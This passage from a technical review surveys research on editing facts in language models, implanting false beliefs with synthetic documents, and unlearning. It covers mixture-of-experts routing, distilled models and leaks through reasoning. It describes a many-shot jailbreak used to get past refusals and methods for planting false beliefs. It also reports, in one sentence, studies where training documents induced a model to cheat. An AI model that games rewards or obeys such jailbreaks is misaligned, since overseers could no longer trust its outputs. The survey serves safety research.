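Their own method avoids a separate training run for each claim. They train one model on documents about thousands of claims, placing each claim in a special field of the prompt before its documents, and then put a new claim in that field. With 100 training claims, the model answered simple questions as if a new claim were true 65% of the time. With 10,000, the rate was 86%, compared with 9% for the original model. The model kept more of its ability to tell what is real, but it abandoned the claim more easily when a user objected. Their experiments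 covered models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. They expect that false beliefs could be harder to implant in more capable models, with their firmer prior knowledge and better view of their own workings. This would run against the trend that Slocum and colleagues found.

### Replacing dangerous knowledge with false knowledge

Wang and colleagues also used the method for unlearning. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on false information about four dangerous subjects, including ricin and methamphetamine production. The edited model still refused direct requests. When the researchers got past the refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance, it almost always gave the false version, such as instructions for a firebomb made with orange juice and baking soda.

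Implanting false beliefs has an advantage over methods that leave a model unable to answer, because an attacker may not notice that anything is wrong. However, an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on the edited model but not on the original, although the answers it extracted were always false. The edited model also scored lower on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests (0.90, down from 0.96).

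The experiment doesn't show whether the true information was gone. Training on incorrect facts was one of the methods that failed Deeb and Roger's relearning test. Wang and colleagues did not run a relearning test, but they suggest a demanding one, which a model would pass if even further training could not teach it to tell its implanted beliefs from its genuine ones. They also leave open whether a user could expose the false answers by cross-checking them, or whether a model with search would find the correct ones.

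### Developers' experiments on their own models

Anthropic's work on Claude is the clearest published case of a developer editing facts in the weights of its own commercial models. The company does not disclose the models' sizes. Training on false documents had little effect on the general abilities of Claude 3.5 Haiku but caused large losses in GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues attribute these losses to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which accepts only conversations, so they had to present each document as a reply to a meaningless message.

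Developers have also published work that uses similar documents to change a model's behavior instead of its factual beliefs. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which documents discussing Claude's tendency to cheat, without showing any cheating, could raise or lower how often a model cheated. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes later alignment work on Claude that also uses synthetic documents.

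Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a trial on Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good qualities, then added example conversations. Early versions of the model could list the qualities but did not reliably show them in conversation, much as gpt-oss recalled facts but did not use them. For weeks, the documents also severely damaged the model's abilities. The final models showed no significant loss of ability, and the team thinks it helped to insert the documents before chat training instead of after it.

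Neither the Claude experiments with false facts nor the Gemini trial used a closed-form edit such as ROME, and neither reported a factual edit to a model that the company later deployed. Wang and colleagues advise caution about using the method outside research, partly because models that come to expect false training data might stop trusting what developers tell them. They recommend that any company using it on a widely deployed model announce this publicly and tell the model that some of its beliefs have been altered, though not necessarily which ones.

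## Mixture-of-experts, distilled and reasoning models

Synthetic documents can implant facts even in Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model. But most editing and unlearning methods were developed on dense models, in which every token passes through every weight. Testing these methods on a larger dense model would not show how they behave when a router chooses among experts. It also would not show how they behave in a distilled model, which learned by imitating another model, or in a system that reasons in writing and searches the web before it answers.

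### How a router complicates an edit

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, the router gives every expert a score for the current token. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …,

where E₁, E₂ and so on are the outputs of the chosen experts and the g's are their weights. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, chooses 8 of 128 experts in each layer. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B chooses 4 of 32.

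Suppose an edit has to move a layer's output by 1 unit toward "Paris", and the router sends the prompt to two experts with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. An editor that changes only the first expert has to move that expert's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.67 units. If the router gives the same expert a weight of 0.2 on a rephrased prompt, the layer's output moves by only 0.33 units. If the router leaves the expert out, the edit has no effect.

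An edit can also change which experts are used in later layers, because the routers there choose experts based on what earlier layers produced. *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3-30B-A3B after 1,000 CounterFact edits, none of them above layer 7. Routing similarity for each token and layer was the number of experts chosen both before and after editing, divided by the number chosen at either time. After plain fine-tuning, it was only 24–31% in layers 11 to 40, so roughly three or four of a token's eight experts stayed the same. Similarity was about as low for unrelated facts as for the edited ones.

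The paper's own method kept the similarity between 87% and 90%. It applies AlphaEdit's rule to each expert separately, allowing changes only in directions that the expert hardly uses for protected facts. Without that rule, the similarity fell to about 73%.

Closed-form editing also takes more computation in mixture-of-experts models. Solving for all 128 experts together means inverting a matrix with 128 times as many rows and columns as one expert needs, and so about 16,000 times as many entries. Gu and colleagues avoid this by updating one expert at a time. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, use an algebraic identity to replace the large matrix with one that has a single row and column per edit, so a batch of 50 edits needs only a 50 × 50 matrix. When they used this shortcut to adapt MEMIT directly,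 the edits worked much less well than MEMIT's record on dense models would suggest. They got competitive results only after they also made the update consistent with the structure that the experts' weights share.

### Weaker generalization on GPT-OSS-20B

*HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a list of edits to one layer. Each edit has a key, computed from the internal state that the edit's prompt produces, and a value to add to the layer's output. HoReN compares the internal state produced by each new prompt with all the keys and applies the closest edit if the cosine similarity is above a threshold.

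Before deciding, HoReN moves the new state slightly toward the keys it most resembles. Suppose two keys point along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a rephrased question produces a state 35° from the first, with a cosine of 0.82. With Fang and colleagues' settings, one step reduces the angle to just under 32° and raises the cosine to 0.851, which passes a threshold of 0.85, the highest they used for Llama models. A state halfway between the two keys would not move. On Llama-3.1-8B, ignoring length raised generalization from 0.07 to 0.33, and adding this step raised it to 0.93.

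HoReN's generalization on ZsRE was between 0.89 and 0.95 after 2,000 to 10,000 edits in three dense models, including one with 32 billion parameters. On GPT-OSS-20B it was only 0.66 to 0.69, although the model still gave the new answer to 99% of the original prompts. Fang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the model's expert layers. They normally attach HoReN to an MLP layer, where the keys identify facts well, but in GPT-OSS-20B they attached it to an attention layer.

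This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Attaching HoReN to an attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B would test it directly. There is also some evidence against it, because Gu and colleagues edited the experts themselves and still found weaker generalization on GPT-OSS-20B in one of two tests:

| Generalization before and after 1,000 edits | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
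|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 15.1% → 94.1% | 14.7% → 44.1% |
| ZsRE | 40.5% → 78.0% | 32.1% → 68.4% |

On ZsRE, the two models gained almost the same amount, so GPT-OSS-20B's lower final score mostly reflects its lower starting point. The gap on CounterFact is real and large, but both models use experts, so having experts can't explain it. Gu and colleagues also compared their own method, HoReN, with four others in the same CounterFact test, and two of those four generalized better on GPT-OSS-20B than on the Qwen model. The difficulty may therefore be specific to GPT-OSS-20B and certain editors, and the HoReN result alone doesn't show that mixture-of-experts models in general resist editing.

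### Unlearning that changes the route

Routing creates a more serious problem for unlearning. Unlearning can lower a model's score on the forget set by routing hazardous questions to experts that contain little relevant knowledge, while leaving the experts that contain it largely unchanged.

*SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of unlearning in mixture-of-experts models. It applied gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU to two mixture-of-experts models and two dense ones, using the WMDP questions. The methods usually damaged general ability much more in the mixture-of-experts models. At first, 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite handled most of the tokens in text from the forget set. As unlearning went on, the model used these experts less. The training then damaged the experts that replaced them, which the model needs for other subjects.

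In one of their controls, they applied gradient ascent only to the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE and left every expert unchanged. The model's WMDP score still fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give, so rerouting alone can make a model fail the hazardous questions. This was not a usable form of unlearning, however, because MMLU also fell to 29.8%.

Freezing the routers does not solve the problem, because a frozen router still selects different experts if the internal states that reach it have changed, as later routers did after Gu and colleagues' edits.

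SEUF finds the expert that responds most strongly to the forget set and trains only that expert and its router. An extra loss term keeps the router sending hazardous tokens to that expert. The table shows the effect of adding SEUF to RMU.

| Model | | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Original | 41.9% | 59.8% |
| | RMU | 26.1% | 35.6% |
| | RMU with SEUF | 25.4% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Original | 38.0% | 55.5% |
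| | RMU | 25.3% | 45.4% |
| | RMU with SEUF | 28.6% | 54.2% |

The large losses under plain RMU seem to conflict with the earlier result for Mixtral 8x7B, which lost only about one point on MMLU. Zhuang and colleagues note that the Mixtral test used a single method with ad hoc adjustments. The number of experts may also matter. Mixtral routes each token to 2 of 8 experts, so an average expert processes a quarter of all tokens. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses 6 of 64, so the share is about 9%. When each expert processes a smaller share of tokens, ordinary text is less likely to reach the experts that unlearning changes most.

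Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, show why this leaves some experts unprotected. If p_f and p_r are the shares of forget and retain tokens that the router sends to an expert, then training on the two sets pushes that expert with strengths

forgetting = p_f × F and protection = λ × p_r × R,

where F and R are the average gradients from the tokens it receives and λ is the weight the developer gives to the retain set. An expert that sees 30% of the forget tokens but 1% of the retain tokens is pushed 30 times harder toward forgetting than toward protection, if F and R are equally large and λ is 1. Raising λ to 30 would balance this expert but tie down others that ordinary text already protects. In a dense model, both p's are always 1, so the problem does not arise.

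Xie and colleagues instead give more weight to the retain tokens that happen to reach the neglected experts. On WMDP, this preserved 9% more general ability than the best competing method at a similar level of forgetting.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, constrain the routers more strictly, allowing only changes that should leave the choice of experts for retained text the same. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary unlearning had lowered the similarity of those choices to between 0.21 and 0.45, and GRIP restored it to at least 0.94. Adding GRIP to RMU raised accuracy on the material the model should keep from 35% to about 65%, close to the 70% of a dense model. Freezing the routers' weights gave a similarity of 0.57 and an accuracy of 32%, no better than ordinary RMU. When Zhu and colleagues made unlearned models use their original experts, some of the missing knowledge came back, though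 much less of it after GRIP.

The three studies disagree about how many experts to change. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing one did the least damage at a given WMDP score. Xie, Zhu and their colleagues reply that knowledge is spread over several experts, so changing one leaves the rest in place. Both claims can be true, because a low WMDP score doesn't show how much knowledge remains. The remaining knowledge matters more than the score to a developer worried about people who download the weights.

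Mixtral was the only model with more than 30 billion parameters in these experiments. Zhuang and colleagues also ran SEUF on it, but left out DeepSeek-R1 for lack of compute. The main lesson for larger systems is therefore that developers should record which experts a model uses before and after unlearning, since a benchmark score alone can't show whether a fact was erased or the question was just routed to different experts.

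### Students in place of their teachers

Because DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, studies of reasoning models often use one of its smaller distilled models instead. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) uses only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is 84 times smaller than R1. HoReN's tests include the same model and a distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither study repeats its tests on R1.

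The models distilled from R1 are poor substitutes for it in editing and unlearning research. They are dense, whereas R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. They also learned most of their facts during the pretraining of the Llama or Qwen models they started from, before they were trained on R1's outputs. Researchers who easily remove a fact from a distilled Llama model therefore learn something about Llama, but little about how R1 stores that fact.

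HoReN's results fit this view. Its matching thresholds were similar for models from the same family and remained similar after training on reasoning. Generalization on the Llama student was 0.95 after 2,000 edits, compared with 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000. With this editor, the student behaved much like the model it was built from, but only an experiment on R1 could show whether the student also behaves like R1, its teacher.

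### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation also changes what a model knows, which affects how far results from a student apply to its teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested the gold standard for unlearning, a model trained without the data to be forgotten. They pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the first to imitate the second until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

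The first model behaved as if it had completely forgotten Korean. Yet when both models were trained on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Matching a retrained model's outputs is therefore not enough to remove knowledge from the weights. The result was the same when the task was to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

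Distillation may offer a way to make unlearning last. A developer first applies an ordinary method such as MaxEnt, which hides the unwanted knowledge, and then trains a new model to reproduce the first model's next-token probabilities. The new model is not given the first model's weights, so most of the hidden knowledge is left behind.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, a version that starts from damaged weights:

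new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2 with a noise value of −0.5 becomes 0.8 − 0.03 = 0.77. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged version until it recovers at least 95% of the abilities it should keep, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a larger α damages the model more, makes the forgetting more durable and takes longer to repair. The right α depends on the subject, since 0.2 helped noticeably with Korean but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

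At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60–80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. For a model pretrained with 10²⁶ operations, UNDO would still need 6–8 × 10²⁵ operations. The method makes most sense for a company that already plans to distill its model into a cheaper one, because unlearning first then takes little extra compute.

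The evidence for larger models is weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues used a milder version with α = 0.25 and text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. The model resisted relearning WMDP knowledge better than it did after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other durable methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and MMLU score. Lee and colleagues expect better results with more training, which a frontier developer would have the resources to do.

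Every student in these experiments had the same architecture as its teacher, so the results don't show what happens when a large model is distilled into a much smaller one. They do show a risk in testing a distilled model in place of its teacher. If a company trains a model to unlearn a subject and then distills it into a new network, the knowledge may be missing from the student but still present in the teacher. A relearning test on the student would then make the teacher look safer than it is. R1's published students have a different problem, because they started from pretrained models that already had knowledge from other sources.

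### Facts that survive in the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, so a fact can disappear from the answer but remain in the steps. R-TOFU tests this with TOFU's 200 invented authors. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasoning for each question, trained the distilled Llama model on the reasoning and answers together, and then tried to make it forget some of the invented authors.

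The table shows results for 1% of the data. Higher is better in every column. The forgetting scores combine several measures of how little the output resembles the original.

| What the unlearning trains | Retained ability | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer becomes "I don't know" | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Reasoning and answer both become "I don't know" | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
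| Hesitant reasoning leads to "I don't know" | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent on answers only | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Gradient ascent on reasoning only | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

In the first row, the model refuses to answer, but its reasoning still contains most of the facts. This method would score best of the five on a test that checked only the answers. Applying gradient ascent to the reasoning worked better than applying it to the answers, even when only the answers were scored, perhaps because the model needed the reasoning to reach them.

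Most of these methods did worse when there was more to forget. When 10% of the data had to be forgotten, the method in the third row dropped from 0.68 to 0.39 for answers and from 0.53 to 0.18 for reasoning. The exception was gradient ascent on answers only, whose answer score rose from 0.37 to 0.58, though its reasoning score fell from 0.18 to 0.13.

Forgotten answers also sometimes returned when Yoon and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning or keep it very short. The method in the second row seemed to have removed the facts completely after four passes through the data, but the model still gave many of them when it had to answer immediately. Testing a reasoning model only with full reasoning, or only with little or none, can therefore miss knowledge that it reveals in the other mode.

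These numbers need some caution because the experimenters taught the model to mention the facts in its reasoning, which caused part of the leak. A model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning might mention them more or less often. The scores also lack a good baseline. Before the model had learned about the authors, its answers had a word overlap of about 0.40 with the correct ones, so a perfect score would not mean perfect forgetting. The 0.92 in the first row partly reflects how few words "I don't know" shares with any real answer.

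*CiPO* (2026) measures leaks in the reasoning and in the answer separately, using a language model to grade the reasoning from 0 (no trace of the removed fact) to 1 (the fact is clearly present). *REDaCT* (2026) tries to stop leaks as they happen. A detector labels each sentence of the reasoning, and if one reveals something from the forget set, the system keeps the text before it, inserts a learned correction and has the model continue from there. It repeats this until it finds no more leaks or reaches a limit, then checks the answer too. Like Suriyakumar and colleagues' correction, this works only while the company keeps the weights private.

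Edits face a related difficulty, because a model that reasons often approaches a fact indirectly. In an undated progress report on knowledge editing, Yao, Chen and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B answered 91% of rephrased questions correctly after being edited with AlphaEdit. But a model edited to name a company's new chief executive may still name the old one when the question is part of a story or requires several steps. The beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted in Qwen3-32B with synthetic documents did survive longer reasoning. This is another reason to prefer varied training text to single-prompt edits for reasoning models.

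### Knowledge that returns without being stored

Even complete removal of a fact may not last if the model can work it out again. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. No document named the city, but distances to three known cities are usually enough to identify it. The trained models could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

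GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden patterns, and smaller models were unreliable when the pattern was complex. This is a reason to distrust reassuring unlearning and filtering results from small models. A filter might remove every document that states a fact but leave hints that only a stronger model can combine to infer it.

The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. The training data consisted of hints about one city, Paris, and the models had already learned a great deal about it, so they only had to connect it with the code. Rebuilding a removed laboratory method from hints scattered through trillions of tokens would be much harder.

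A simpler way around unlearning is to supply the missing fact in the prompt. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't prevent a model from using forbidden knowledge supplied in its prompt. A model that has forgotten a dangerous reaction but kept ordinary chemistry may understand a description of the reaction and explain the next step. Their argument is conceptual, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did use hazardous information from their prompts. Better models generally make better use of information in the prompt, so this weakness probably grows with ability.

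A model with a search tool can look up the unlearned information, so the user doesn't have to supply it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what a model reads and writes. A developer could measure how much protection unlearning adds by testing the original and unlearned models alone, with a relevant document, and with search. If the two models differ only when tested alone, unlearning has done little to limit what users of the complete system can learn.
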